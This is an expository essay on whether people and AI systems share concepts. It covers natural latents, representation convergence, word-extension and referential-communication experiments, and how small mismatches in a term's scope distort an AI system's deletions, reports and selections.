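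Alice's latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ). If Alice already knows the species, the bark tells her nothing more about the leaves.
- **Redundancy:** each observation determines Λ on its own, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). Alice can identify the species from the bark alone or from the leaves alone.

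Wentworth and Lorell's example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can determine the temperature from any moderately large portion of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the details of one portion from those of another some distance away.

Their theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

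Redundancy is enough because if the bark and the leaves each reveal the species, they share the information about species. Bob's latent has to account for everything we can learn about one from the other, so it must contain that information too. Redundancy is also necessary. Suppose Bob uses a complete description of the bark as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because someone who has that description learns nothing more about the bark from the leaves. Alice's guarantee must cover this choice, so the bark alone must determine her latent. The same argument with a description of the leaves shows that the leaves alone must determine it as well.

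If both agents' latents are natural, each latent determines the other. The chatbot that relies on the bark and the forester who relies on the leaves could then translate between their categories.

The theorem also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of a thousand flips. Either batch nearly always shows which side the coin favours, unless the coin is close to fair. On average, one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

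Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose older trees have rougher bark and smaller leaves. Alice can then learn something about a tree's leaves from its bark even if she knows the species, so species alone doesn't satisfy mediation. She could add age to her latent, but to satisfy redundancy, she would then have to be able to tell a tree's age from its leaves.

Categories with a tolerance raise a different problem. Suppose two photographs of a tile each reveal the ratio of its length to its width and have nothing else in common. The ratio is then a natural latent. "Square to within five per cent" is not, because the photographs share the exact ratio, say 1.03, which we could not work out from knowing only that the tile passes. The theorem guarantees that both agents' latents contain the ratio, but the agents can still draw the boundary of "square" in different places.

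The theorem's most important assumption here is that both agents make the same predictions, including about combinations neither has seen yet. If Alice expects green emeralds in 2030 and Bob expects blue ones, they don't satisfy it. So the theorem can't show that agreement on past cases will continue. It shows that if two agents already make the same predictions, certain of their concepts must be translatable. This helps somewhat with Quine's worry about people who behave alike but mean different things, though it doesn't distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, since one is present whenever the other is. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the agents would still have to work out which words stand for natural latents.

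In *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, Hu (2025) explains how a few examples can be enough to share a category. You can tell someone that avocados are edible without listing every avocado. A few examples or a short description will usually let them work out the rest, if they have had similar experiences and organised them in a similar way. Explaining "horse" to people who have never seen one takes much longer. Hu makes this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. No procedure can calculate this length for every string, so the theory is more useful for explaining why short explanations often work than for checking whether a particular chatbot has understood one.

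### Whether the representations of AI models converge

Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that different AI models develop similar internal representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, whether they learn from text or images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but says researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

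*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual measurements exaggerate the similarity of large models. When a model represents each item with more numbers, some measures of similarity rise by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that images no longer matched their texts, and reran the whole comparison each time, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data rarely reached.

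Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with accompanying text. One common measure, linear CKA, compares the overall arrangement of the items. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure calculates the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. The researchers concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods, and found little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement.

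Two later papers question how to interpret that contrast. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the global trend may have disappeared because of how Gröger and colleagues corrected for choosing the best layers, and concludes that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence for shared neighbourhoods is therefore stronger than the evidence against a shared overall arrangement.

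Shared neighbourhoods give some reason to expect agreement on new cases that closely resemble old ones. But suppose two models each apply "elm" to any tree within a fixed distance of the known elms. If they agree about which trees are closest but not about the distances, one may call a new tree an elm when the other does not. The correlation of 0.85 shows that the overlap between neighbourhoods grows with capability, but the overlap may still be small. Gröger and colleagues also compared models only with each other, not with people.

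*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that the similarity could come from correlations that both models picked up by accident, which is another reason why shared structure doesn't settle what the representations are about. The paper suggests improving the hypothesis by looking at how models use their representations in tasks.

### How people and models extend new words

The most direct evidence comes from teaching people and models a new word and seeing what else they apply it to. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) studied whether two people who settle on a name for one thing also come to describe similar things alike. In each of 151 pairs, the partners first separately described 20 tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. They then played a reference game with ten other tangrams, in which one partner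 described a tangram and the other had to pick it out. Five of the ten were the target in each of five rounds, and the other five were the target only once. Finally, the partners again described the original 20, each of which resembled one of the tangrams in the game.

After the game, partners' descriptions of the similar but undiscussed shapes were more alike, by 0.03 on a text-similarity scale with a maximum of 1. This small increase could have another cause. The partners had spent the game learning what sort of description worked for each other, which might have made all their descriptions more alike. A better test is whether the increase was larger for shapes that resembled the five repeated targets. The estimated difference was only 0.01, and its 95% interval included zero. Ji and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 15.5, which they take as strong evidence for a difference.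 But that is about the ratio of 0.94, the probability they give for an effect, to the remaining 0.06. The Bayes factor therefore seems to compare an effect in the expected direction with one in the opposite direction, not with no effect.

There is somewhat better evidence that agreement extends to new cases that look like the known ones. The more a new shape looked like one from the game, the more closely a player's description of it matched the one they had used before, and this match weakened fastest among the closest look-alikes. Some of this is expected, because people tend to describe similar shapes similarly anyway. But Ji and colleagues report that partners' agreement depended more strongly on visual similarity after the game than before it. Their results suggest that a new convention extends to things that closely resemble the one people first used it for.

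The choice of examples can strongly affect which new cases people apply a word to. Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, reanalysed experiments in which 520 adults learned made-up words from pictures and then chose which other pictures the words applied to. After seeing three examples of one narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, people extended the word to 1.1% of pictures from the wider category, such as other animals. After three examples from across the wider category, they extended it to 77.5%. By Vera's main measure of visual distance, these pictures were about equally far from the examples in both cases (0.892 and 0.845). People seem to have considered why someone would choose those examples, which a measure of resemblance doesn't capture.

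Vera also gave the same pictures to simple artificial learners that accept any image within a set distance of the average example. Moving from narrow to broad examples raised people's acceptance by 76 percentage points, but raised the learners' acceptance by at most 67, whatever single cut-off distance was used. In another comparison, two learners accepted the same proportion of images from the taught category but chose different ones. These learners are far simpler than a chatbot, but the same problem could affect any comparison based on totals. A forester and a chatbot could each call 40% of the trees elms and still pick different trees.

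Language models can go beyond the examples they have seen. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes how a model can assign a high probability to a pair of words it has never seen together, if each word occurs in the same contexts as other words of its type. The paper concludes that a model's category is a continuous region in its representation space, including places where the model has seen no examples.

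People and language models may extend the same evidence differently. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people who learned to use invented verbs such as "blorked" in active sentences readily extended what they had learned to passive ones. Language models showed a clearly different pattern, and the paper concludes that people and models naturally make different kinds of generalisation.

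Giving a model expectations closer to people's may help it agree with them on new cases. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) tested a model called ERMI, which takes its expectations about categories from language models. After learning two categories, people and ERMI sorted seven new items. ERMI matched people's preferences on most of them and came much closer overall than a comparison model. But it did no better than chance on one item that most people put in the second category.

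In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested models that take in images as well as text. They showed people and five models a picture of an object with an invented name, and then a version that an image generator had altered in up to 20 steps, with changes such as removing parts, bending the shape and changing the texture. People and models rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that both objects could have the name. Thirty people gave 2,400 ratings in total.

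People and models largely agreed about which changes mattered. Both lowered their ratings most when an object gained or lost parts, and the correlations between their ratings ranged from about 0.69 to 0.93. But the models kept applying the name longer. After ten steps of removing parts or bending the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. Someone who tested only slightly altered objects would have found close agreement.

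Part of the gap may come from a tendency to agree with any suggestion in the question. When Tür and colleagues showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects, it still rated them 6 in 30% of cases. The five models, which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also small or fairly old by 2026, so newer ones might stop closer to where people do.

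## How small mismatches affect instructions and reports

A person and an AI system might agree on whether a word applies in 99.5% of cases. Whether the remaining 0.5% matters depends on what the person wants to do with the word.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list his wife gave him while a detective writes down everything he takes. If the basket doesn't match the wife's list, the man has bought the wrong things, whereas a mismatch with the detective's list is an error in what the detective wrote. An instruction to an AI system is like the wife's list, and a report from the system is like the detective's.

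Suppose an office manager tells an AI system to delete every file that contains personal data. The system deletes the files that contain what it counts as personal data, but whether those were the right files depends on what the manager counts as personal data. If the system instead reports that a folder contains no personal data, it bases the report on what it counts, and she comes to believe that the folder contains nothing she would count.

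### Extra files and missed files

In an invented example, the office has 100,000 files, and the manager counts 1,000 of them as containing personal data. The system agrees with her on 99.5% of the files, which leaves 500 mismatches.

If all 500 are extra files, the system flags 1,500, and a third of them are wrong. If it deletes what it flags, she loses 500 files she wanted to keep. If all 500 are omissions, the system finds only half of the files she was looking for, and if it reports that there are no others, that report is false.

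Two standard measures distinguish these cases. *Precision* is the share of items flagged by the system that the person also counts under the term. *Recall* is the share of items the person counts under the term that the system also flags.

| Mismatches | Files flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 extras | 1,500 | 67% | 100% |
| 500 omissions | 500 | 100% | 50% |
| 250 of each | 1,000 | 75% | 75% |

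Overall agreement hides these differences because it mostly reflects the 98,500 or more files that neither the manager nor the system counts. A system that flagged nothing would still agree with the manager on 99% of the files. Precision and recall depend on how the mismatch rate *m* compares with the share *p* of items that the person counts. If every mismatch is an extra, precision is *p*/(*p* + *m*). If every mismatch is an omission, recall is 1 − *m*/*p*. In the office, *p* is 1% and *m* is 0.5%. If half the files contained personal data, the same mismatch rate would leave both measures at about 99%.

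Researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha to correct for this. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, given how often each label occurs. For the office, it is about 0.80 if all the mismatches are extras and 0.66 if they are all omissions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, human coders agreed 90% of the time about whether a text concerned commercial issues, but their alpha was only 0.37.

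Real mismatches can be as one-sided as the invented ones. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a language model and a human annotator judged whether each of 300 generated texts stated that a patient had a particular diagnosis. The model found 51 that did. The human rejected 19 of those, or 37%, and found none that the model had missed. In 15 of the 19, the model had cited only symptoms, so the two seem to have differed about what counts as stating a diagnosis. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of Bengali social media, the pattern was the opposite, and the models missed an average of about 37 of the 46 posts that people labelled hateful.

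The term "personal data" can produce both kinds of mismatch. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four automatic detectors on scanned documents. The address detectors did not distinguish a person's home address from an employer's, so anyone who cares only about home addresses would get extra results. The detectors also found only 70% to 97% of the documents that contained Social Security numbers.

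### How the wording of a report matters

A report that is true as the system uses "personal data" may be false as the manager uses the term, depending on the report's wording and on how the two uses differ.

| Report | If all mismatches are extras | If all mismatches are omissions |
|---|---|---|
| "Some files in this folder contain personal data" | may be false | true |
| "All files in this folder contain personal data" | may be false | true |
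| "No file in this folder contains personal data" | true | may be false |
| "Every file with personal data is in the archive" | true | may be false |
| "*n* files contain personal data" | *n* is an upper limit | *n* is a lower limit |

If the only mismatches are extra files that the system counts and the manager doesn't, a folder with none of the system's files also has none of hers, but a folder with some of the system's files may still have none of hers. If the only mismatches are files that the system omits, a folder with some of the system's files also has some of hers, but a folder with none of the system's files may still have some of hers.

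When both kinds of mismatch occur, a claim about "some" items is much more likely to be true than a claim about "all" of them. Suppose a system flags all ten files in a folder, and each flag has an independent 75% chance of being right. "Some of these files contain personal data" is false only if all ten flags are wrong, which has a probability of about one in a million. "All of these files contain personal data" has only about a 6% chance of being true. Real mismatches are rarely independent, since one odd rule can affect a whole folder, but the difference is large enough that "some" is still the safer claim.

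Counts can be right by accident. If the system includes 250 files that the manager wouldn't and omits 250 that she would, it still reports 1,000 files, the same number as hers. She could safely use the count to estimate how long a review will take, but she shouldn't delete the files on the list.

*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) found that a language model's reports were more reliable when it said no category applied than when it said one did. The model and one human annotator matched passages from online platforms' terms and conditions to categories from a European Union database on content moderation. The annotator agreed on all 15 passages where the model found no category, but assigned at least one category to only 37 of the 60 passages where the model had done so.

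The results were worse for particular categories, with 30% precision and 43% recall, so the model assigned about 1.4 times as many labels as the annotator. The study therefore treats its counts as upper limits. It accepts that a category is absent only if the model has identified it elsewhere in the material. Accuracy was 94%, but a model that assigned no labels would have scored about 96%, because only 3.8% of the possible labels applied.

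A claim that there are no other relevant items is hard to check, because any exceptions are among the items everyone has rejected. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes a literature search in which four screening procedures all rejected the same 209 records. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them. When the researchers reread the titles and abstracts of those 13, they judged 11 clearly irrelevant but could not confidently exclude the other two.

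### Choosing one item from many

In a second invented example, a buyer asks an AI system to choose the cheapest "safe" supplier from 1,000. The buyer counts 600 suppliers as safe. The system counts those 600 and five more, so the two agree on 99.5% of the suppliers. The buyer requires factories to have sprinklers but the system does not, and the five extra suppliers' factories have none.

If the buyer had asked for the nearest safe supplier, and distance had nothing to do with sprinklers, the system would pick one of the five with a probability of 5/605, or about 0.8%. But sprinklers cost money, and suppliers without them can charge less. Suppose the 600 acceptable suppliers charge between $100 and $200 a unit, spread evenly over that range. The other five would charge prices from the same range but can take off $40. Each then has a 40% chance of charging less than $100, which is cheaper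 than any acceptable supplier. The probability that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92,

and the system will then choose an unsafe supplier. If going without sprinklers saved more than $100 a unit, it would do so every time. Agreement of 99.5% gives the buyer no protection in that case, because the request for the lowest price leads straight to the suppliers that the two disagree about. Five omissions would have done far less harm, since the buyer might only have paid slightly more.

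This is related to Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a form of the law in which optimising a measure leads to cases where the measure no longer correlates with the goal.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that, for measures on a continuous scale, the danger of selecting by a measure that agrees closely with the goal depends on how often the two are extremely far apart. If large gaps are as rare as in a normal distribution, selecting the top candidates does little harm. If they are more common, selecting less than about the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99.

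*Embedded Agency* also describes a milder way of choosing, called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the best one. If the system picked at random from the sixty cheapest suppliers that it counts as safe, at most five would be unsafe, so the chance of picking an unsafe one would be at most about 8%. The buyer would typically pay about 5% more than the cheapest acceptable supplier's price. Picking from the cheapest six would help much less, because five of those could be unsafe.

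### What counts as a "responsive" document

Lawyers in American lawsuits have to search huge collections for documents that are "responsive" to the other side's requests. In 2026 the law firm Redgrave compared an AI tool with a 24-person team that used older machine-learning software. Both searched the same 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. In *Results Are In*, published on the website of the company that sells the tool, study co-author Keeling explains that a responsive document had to contain evidence that someone had complied with federal requirements, violated them or recklessly disregarded them, and that mentioning opioids or sales was not enough.

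An expert independently reviewed a random sample of 1,000 documents and counted 73 as responsive. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data. The percentages they give imply these results for the sample:

| | AI tool | Review team |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Extra documents | 160 | 73 |
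| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Overall agreement with the expert | 83.1% | 90.1% |

The team agreed with the expert more often but missed nearly three times as many responsive documents. Keeling thinks the tool's extra documents are often worth the trouble, because one missed document can change a case or a settlement.

Cormack and Grossman doubt the study shows that the tool is better. The expert, the team and the person who wrote the tool's instructions understood responsiveness differently, so the scores may partly reflect whose understanding was closer to the expert's. The comparison was also uneven, because the team's reviewers could reject what their software found, while nobody reviewed what the AI tool found. If the same reviewers have the final say over both, the tool's recall falls to 59.5%, slightly below the team's 64%.

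*Gen AI TAR*, Cameron's commentary in the legal technology press, reports that a team checked the documents it had set aside and estimated that it had found 100% of the responsive ones. A random sample put the figure at 64%. When a reviewer wrongly rejected a document, the software learned from that rejection, and the check could not detect the mistake. A lawyer who relied on the check would have sincerely but wrongly told the client that nothing was missing.

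When the expert re-examined 151 documents that he had rejected and the tool had flagged, this time seeing the tool's reasons, he changed his mind about ten. Counting those ten as responsive would raise the tool's precision from 29% to 33%. Cameron points out that the tool may have corrected the expert or merely persuaded him, and that nobody tested whether he would also have changed his mind about documents he had accepted.

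The other side in a lawsuit may never see such figures. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes a ruling on the same AI tool. The court did not require the party using the tool to disclose its error rate or to estimate how many responsive documents remained among those the party had set aside.

### Comparing groups

A colleague might interpret a request no better than an AI system. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students and 13 models applied the same written definitions of 14 concepts to 100 texts per concept. On the seven concepts where the students agreed most, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the students' alpha fell to 0.28, while those same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The students had no training in applying the definitions,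 so a practised team would probably have agreed more. The office manager would still lose the wrong files even if a colleague would have misread her request just as often.

The accuracy of a report that compares groups depends on how mismatches are distributed between them. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patients, half of whom took a new drug that multiplied the odds of a bad reaction by about 2.7. One simulated labeller missed 25% of the reactions among patients on the drug but only 1% among the others. It was 93.6% accurate, yet its labels made the drug appear to multiply the odds by only 1.4. Another missed 3% of the reactions among patients on the drug and 30% among the others. It was 93.8% accurate, but its labels gave an estimate of 4.2. A third labeller mislabelled 15% of all patients at random, yet its estimate of 1.9 was closer to the true value than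 either of the others.

Yang and Wang also had eight models relabel news from Russian state television. The original study had found that the broadcaster mentioned officials more in good economic news than in bad. Labels from two of the models reversed that finding. Any two sets of labels differed on at least 29% of the items, though, so these mismatches were not small.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used labels from 18 language models to test 2,361 comparisons between groups of texts. Even the best model, which newer ones have since overtaken, led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the models' labels changed whether a difference was statistically significant, or reversed its direction. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, where a result can count as wrong even if the estimate barely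 changes.

Mismatches can also concentrate on one subject without changing the overall score much. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers trained programs to detect hate speech in comments about immigration. About 1% of the test comments were about border control. Among the comments the programs wrongly flagged, that share was four to five times as high when language models had labeled the training data, and 2.4 times as high when people had. Leaving out the topic changed the overall score by at most 0.004. The test set had only about eleven comments on border control, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a moderator who told such a program to remove hateful comments could suppress one minor topic far more than the others without being able to tell from the overall score.

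## What communication experiments show

The office manager and the buyer got bad results because the AI system applied a word to a slightly different range of things than they did. Some theorists of language think such differences are normal between people too, and that conversation doesn't need shared meanings as long as the parties coordinate what they do. Researchers can test this by giving two parties a task that requires them to exchange signals, then checking how each interprets them.

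### Communication as coordination

David Lewis gave the idea a precise form in his 1969 book *Convention*. He started from simple cases, as Planer and Godfrey-Smith recount in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (2020). One was Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant the British army was coming by land and two meant it was coming by sea.

In a *signalling game*, a sender knows the state of the world, and a receiver can act but doesn't know the state. The sender's rule *f* assigns a signal to each state, and the receiver's rule *g* assigns an act to each signal. Both players want to succeed, and they do so in state *s* if *g*(*f*(*s*)) is the right act for *s*. Lewis called the two rules a *signalling system* if each state has its own signal and the receiver always responds with the right act.

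One lantern for the sea and two for land would have worked just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that conventions are "up to us" in this sense. But some stable arrangements are useless. If the watchman always hangs one lantern and the rider always prepares for the likelier route, neither can do better by changing only his own rule.

Lewis intended the model as a reply to Quine's scepticism about meaning. *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* notes that Lewis assumed rational agents whose thoughts were already about things. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection can also produce signalling systems, so the model's senders and receivers don't need to reason.

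Kabbach and Herbelot (2022), in *Language without shared meaning*, draw the stronger conclusion that the function of language is *coordination*, which does not require shared meaning. They reserve the word "communication" for exchanges that do. Speakers can't inspect each other's concepts and can observe only open disagreement. Two people can agree that kittens are cute without agreeing on why, or on the age at which a kitten becomes a cat. They do have to agree to call the animal in front of them a cat and not a dog, but each can do so with a private concept. In an earlier paper, *Avoiding Conflict* (2021), Kabbach and Herbelot describe such concepts as compatible even if the concepts differ.

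This version of the view doesn't require shared concepts, but it still seems to involve some shared reference, since both people apply "cat" to the same animal. Could two parties coordinate without shared reference too?

### Perfect scores with opposite codes

*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a signalling game whose players share almost nothing except the signals and the rewards. The sender sees a colour, either red or green, and sends a signal. The receiver, who can't see the colour, opens or closes a switch. One act is right for red and the other for green, but the players aren't told which. Both get a reward of 1 if the act is right and −1 if it is wrong. The sender never sees what the receiver did. Each player sometimes sends and sometimes receives.

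The players were simple learning programs, not people or language models. Each program kept a running total of the rewards it had received after sending each signal in each state, and separate totals for each act it had performed on receiving each signal. It then favoured the signals and acts with the highest totals. Kondylidis and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times with two players, and each run lasted 10,000 episodes.

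By the end, the pairs were earning the full reward. Kondylidis and colleagues counted the sender's intent as met if the sender, on receiving its own signal, would have done what the receiver did. This happened in only 49% of episodes. They called the rest *successful misunderstandings*, because the players earned the reward while interpreting the signal differently.

Suppose that opening the switch is right for red and closing it is right for green, and that the signals are *ba* and *ku*. A pair can succeed every time with opposite codes:

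1. Player A sees red and sends *ba*. Player B opens the switch on hearing *ba*, which is right.
2. A sees green and sends *ku*. B closes the switch on hearing *ku*, which is right.
3. B sees green and sends *ba*. A closes the switch on hearing *ba*, which is right.
4. B sees red and sends *ku*. A opens the switch on hearing *ku*, which is right.

A sends *ba* for red but would close the switch if it received *ba*, so B never responds to a signal as A would. The rewards can't correct this, because each one's sending rule has to match only the other's receiving rule. If A assumed that B responded to *ba* as A does, A would wrongly conclude that closing the switch is right for red.

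Most pairs either always met the sender's intent or never did, so the figure of 49% does not mean that a typical pair misunderstood each other half the time. Kondylidis and colleagues report that each group made up about 40% of the runs, although their standard deviation suggests that each was closer to half. With two signals and two states there are only two possible codes, so players that settled on their sending codes independently would match half the time. With three of each there are six codes, and they would match one time in six.

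"Misunderstanding" may be too strong a word for any single exchange. A Swede and a Dane can each speak their own language and understand the other's, and nobody would say that they misunderstand each other. Unlike A and B, though, they know they are using two languages. If we treat *ba* as a word in one common vocabulary, it stands for red when A sends it and for green when B does, so the pair coordinates perfectly without sharing reference.

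A similar gap could exist between instructions and reports. If a system always deletes the right files when the manager asks it to remove "personal data", she has tested how it responds to the term but not how it uses the term in its own reports. A complete reversal would be surprising in a language model, which learns to read and write from the same text, but correct deletions still don't establish that its reports use the term correctly.

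### When a third player joins

After 10,000 episodes, Kondylidis and colleagues added a third player and let all three play for another 10,000. The average reward settled at about 0.80 of the maximum, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Pairs with matching codes had no lasting trouble after the third player joined, but pairs with opposite codes generally did.

The newcomer hears A use *ba* for red and B use it for green. It has one rule for *ba*, whoever sends it, so it can be right only half the time, and it does no better as a sender. If A and B kept their codes, the group would succeed in all the episodes A and B play together (a third of the total) and in half of the rest, or two-thirds overall. If half the groups had this problem and the others had none, the average success rate would be 5/6, or 0.83, close to the observed 0.80.

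The learning rule probably made recovery harder. Kondylidis and colleagues write that the players made random choices only during the first 5,000 episodes, and that the original pair brought totals from thousands of episodes into the new group. People would probably notice the failures and change their usage sooner.

In groups of three in which every player played with the other two from the start, players did what the sender intended 98% of the time, and a fourth player could join successfully. This follows from the structure of the game. If the players are A, B and C, B has to understand both A and C, so A and C must send the same code. A also has to understand C, so A must understand its own code.

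The group needs all of these pairings. When two of the three players never played each other, the rewards were again nearly perfect, but the sender's intent was met only half the time. Once those two started playing each other, the average reward fell to 0.71. They could have adapted to the third player in the same way and still failed to understand each other, because each sent messages in one code and interpreted them using the opposite one.

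### What artificial players agree on

Some programs agree closely with each other but not with people. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) studied programs that learned to pick out images for each other. The programs' internal representations matched almost perfectly but did not capture the conceptual properties of the objects in the images. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) describes a finding that such programs succeed even when the images are random noise, presumably by relying on fine visual detail that means nothing to people.

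In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023), Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues had image-processing networks with different designs develop a common way of referring to objects. The researchers found some evidence that it captured meaningful features of the objects, and a new network could learn it easily.

People and a language model can also build a vocabulary together. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) taught people and the model Llama 3 70B made-up words such as "watopo" for items that differed in shape, colour and number. Partners then took turns naming items for each other. Pairs of people, pairs of models and 15 mixed pairs all came to communicate reliably, and the mixed pairs' vocabularies ended up more like the human ones. However, the model received a written list of each item's shape,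 colour and number instead of seeing the items. The experimenters had therefore already chosen the categories for it, which made the task much easier than agreeing on how to describe something unfamiliar.

### Describing baskets and tangrams

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used pictures of baskets, which have no obvious individual names. One partner, the director, saw 12 baskets in a particular order and described them. The other, the matcher, had the same baskets mixed with a few extras and had to put the right 12 in that order. The partners could exchange as many messages as they liked. They played four rounds, with a new order each time. A person or GPT-5.2 could take either role, and 89 pairs completed the task.

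| Director | Matcher | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 80% | +4.0 points | Few words, and fewer each round |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 92% | −5.3 points | About three times as many words as two people at first, with no reliable decrease |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 85% | −15.3 points | About twice as many words as two people at first, with no reliable decrease |
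| Person | GPT-5.2 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points, not reliably different from zero | Most words and messages |

People shortened their descriptions while keeping many of the same words. One pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent". Psychologists call such a temporary agreement between partners a *conceptual pact*. GPT-5.2 kept writing long descriptions and sometimes added details to descriptions that had already worked.

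The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so even a matcher who understood every description would have misplaced some. The model also ran with reasoning turned off, and in later rounds it had the text of earlier rounds but not their pictures.

In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of identical models the earlier pictures as well, and the models' accuracy was high. The models remained wordy when told only to be informative but concise. When they were told forcefully to shorten their descriptions, GPT-5.5 went from about five words per basket to fewer than three, and its accuracy stayed at 97.5%. The two sets of instructions differed in other ways too, so the demand for brevity may not explain the whole change.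 Still, the models could use short labels, though they did not adopt them just because their partner already knew which basket they meant.

A model may communicate more easily with a copy of itself than with a person. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 models, and mixed pairs of a person and a model, using ten tangrams. The director described one figure at a time for the matcher to pick out, and both then saw whether the choice was correct. Each figure came up five times. Between the first and last time, accuracy rose from 81% to 93% for pairs of people and from 56% to 99% for pairs of models. For mixed pairs, it rose only from 54% to about 70%.

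People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, such as an ice skater, while pairs of models mostly described the figures' geometry. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they told GPT-5 to use short comparisons. The mixed pairs' messages became about as short as those between people, but the mixed pairs were still less accurate than pairs of people. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures before they can build conventions.

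That may be right, but the starting scores complicate it. If copies of GPT-5 interpreted the figures the same way, we might expect them to understand each other's first descriptions better than a person would. But they started at 56%, hardly above the mixed pairs, and gained their advantage only after feedback. Whatever the copies had in common seems to have helped them more with learning from feedback than with understanding a new description.

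Zeng, Li and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. These mixed pairs generally did worse than pairs made up of two GPT-5.2s, so some of the difficulty may come from differences between any two systems, not just between people and AI. But the researchers ran each pairing at most twice.

### Shared history or a common vocabulary

Two partners may use the same words because they agreed on them, or because each chose the words that anyone like them would choose. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate these explanations. They compared 42 recorded games between people with 45 games between pairs of GPT-5 models. In both sets, partners repeatedly described coloured tangram pieces.

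The researchers then created artificial pairs by combining a round from one real pair with a round from another. The two rounds had the same target, came from similar points in their games and, where possible, had similar numbers of messages and the same outcome. Both speakers in an artificial pair had experience describing the target, but not to each other. If real partners have more words in common than artificial partners do, the difference is evidence that their shared history matters.

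When people played together, about one in five of their messages contained wording that both partners used, not counting very common words. Artificial pairs, made up of people who had not played together, shared almost no wording, with only 14 shared expressions across 21 pairs. GPT-5 partners shared wording about equally often whether or not they had played together, in an average of 97.9% of messages in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones.

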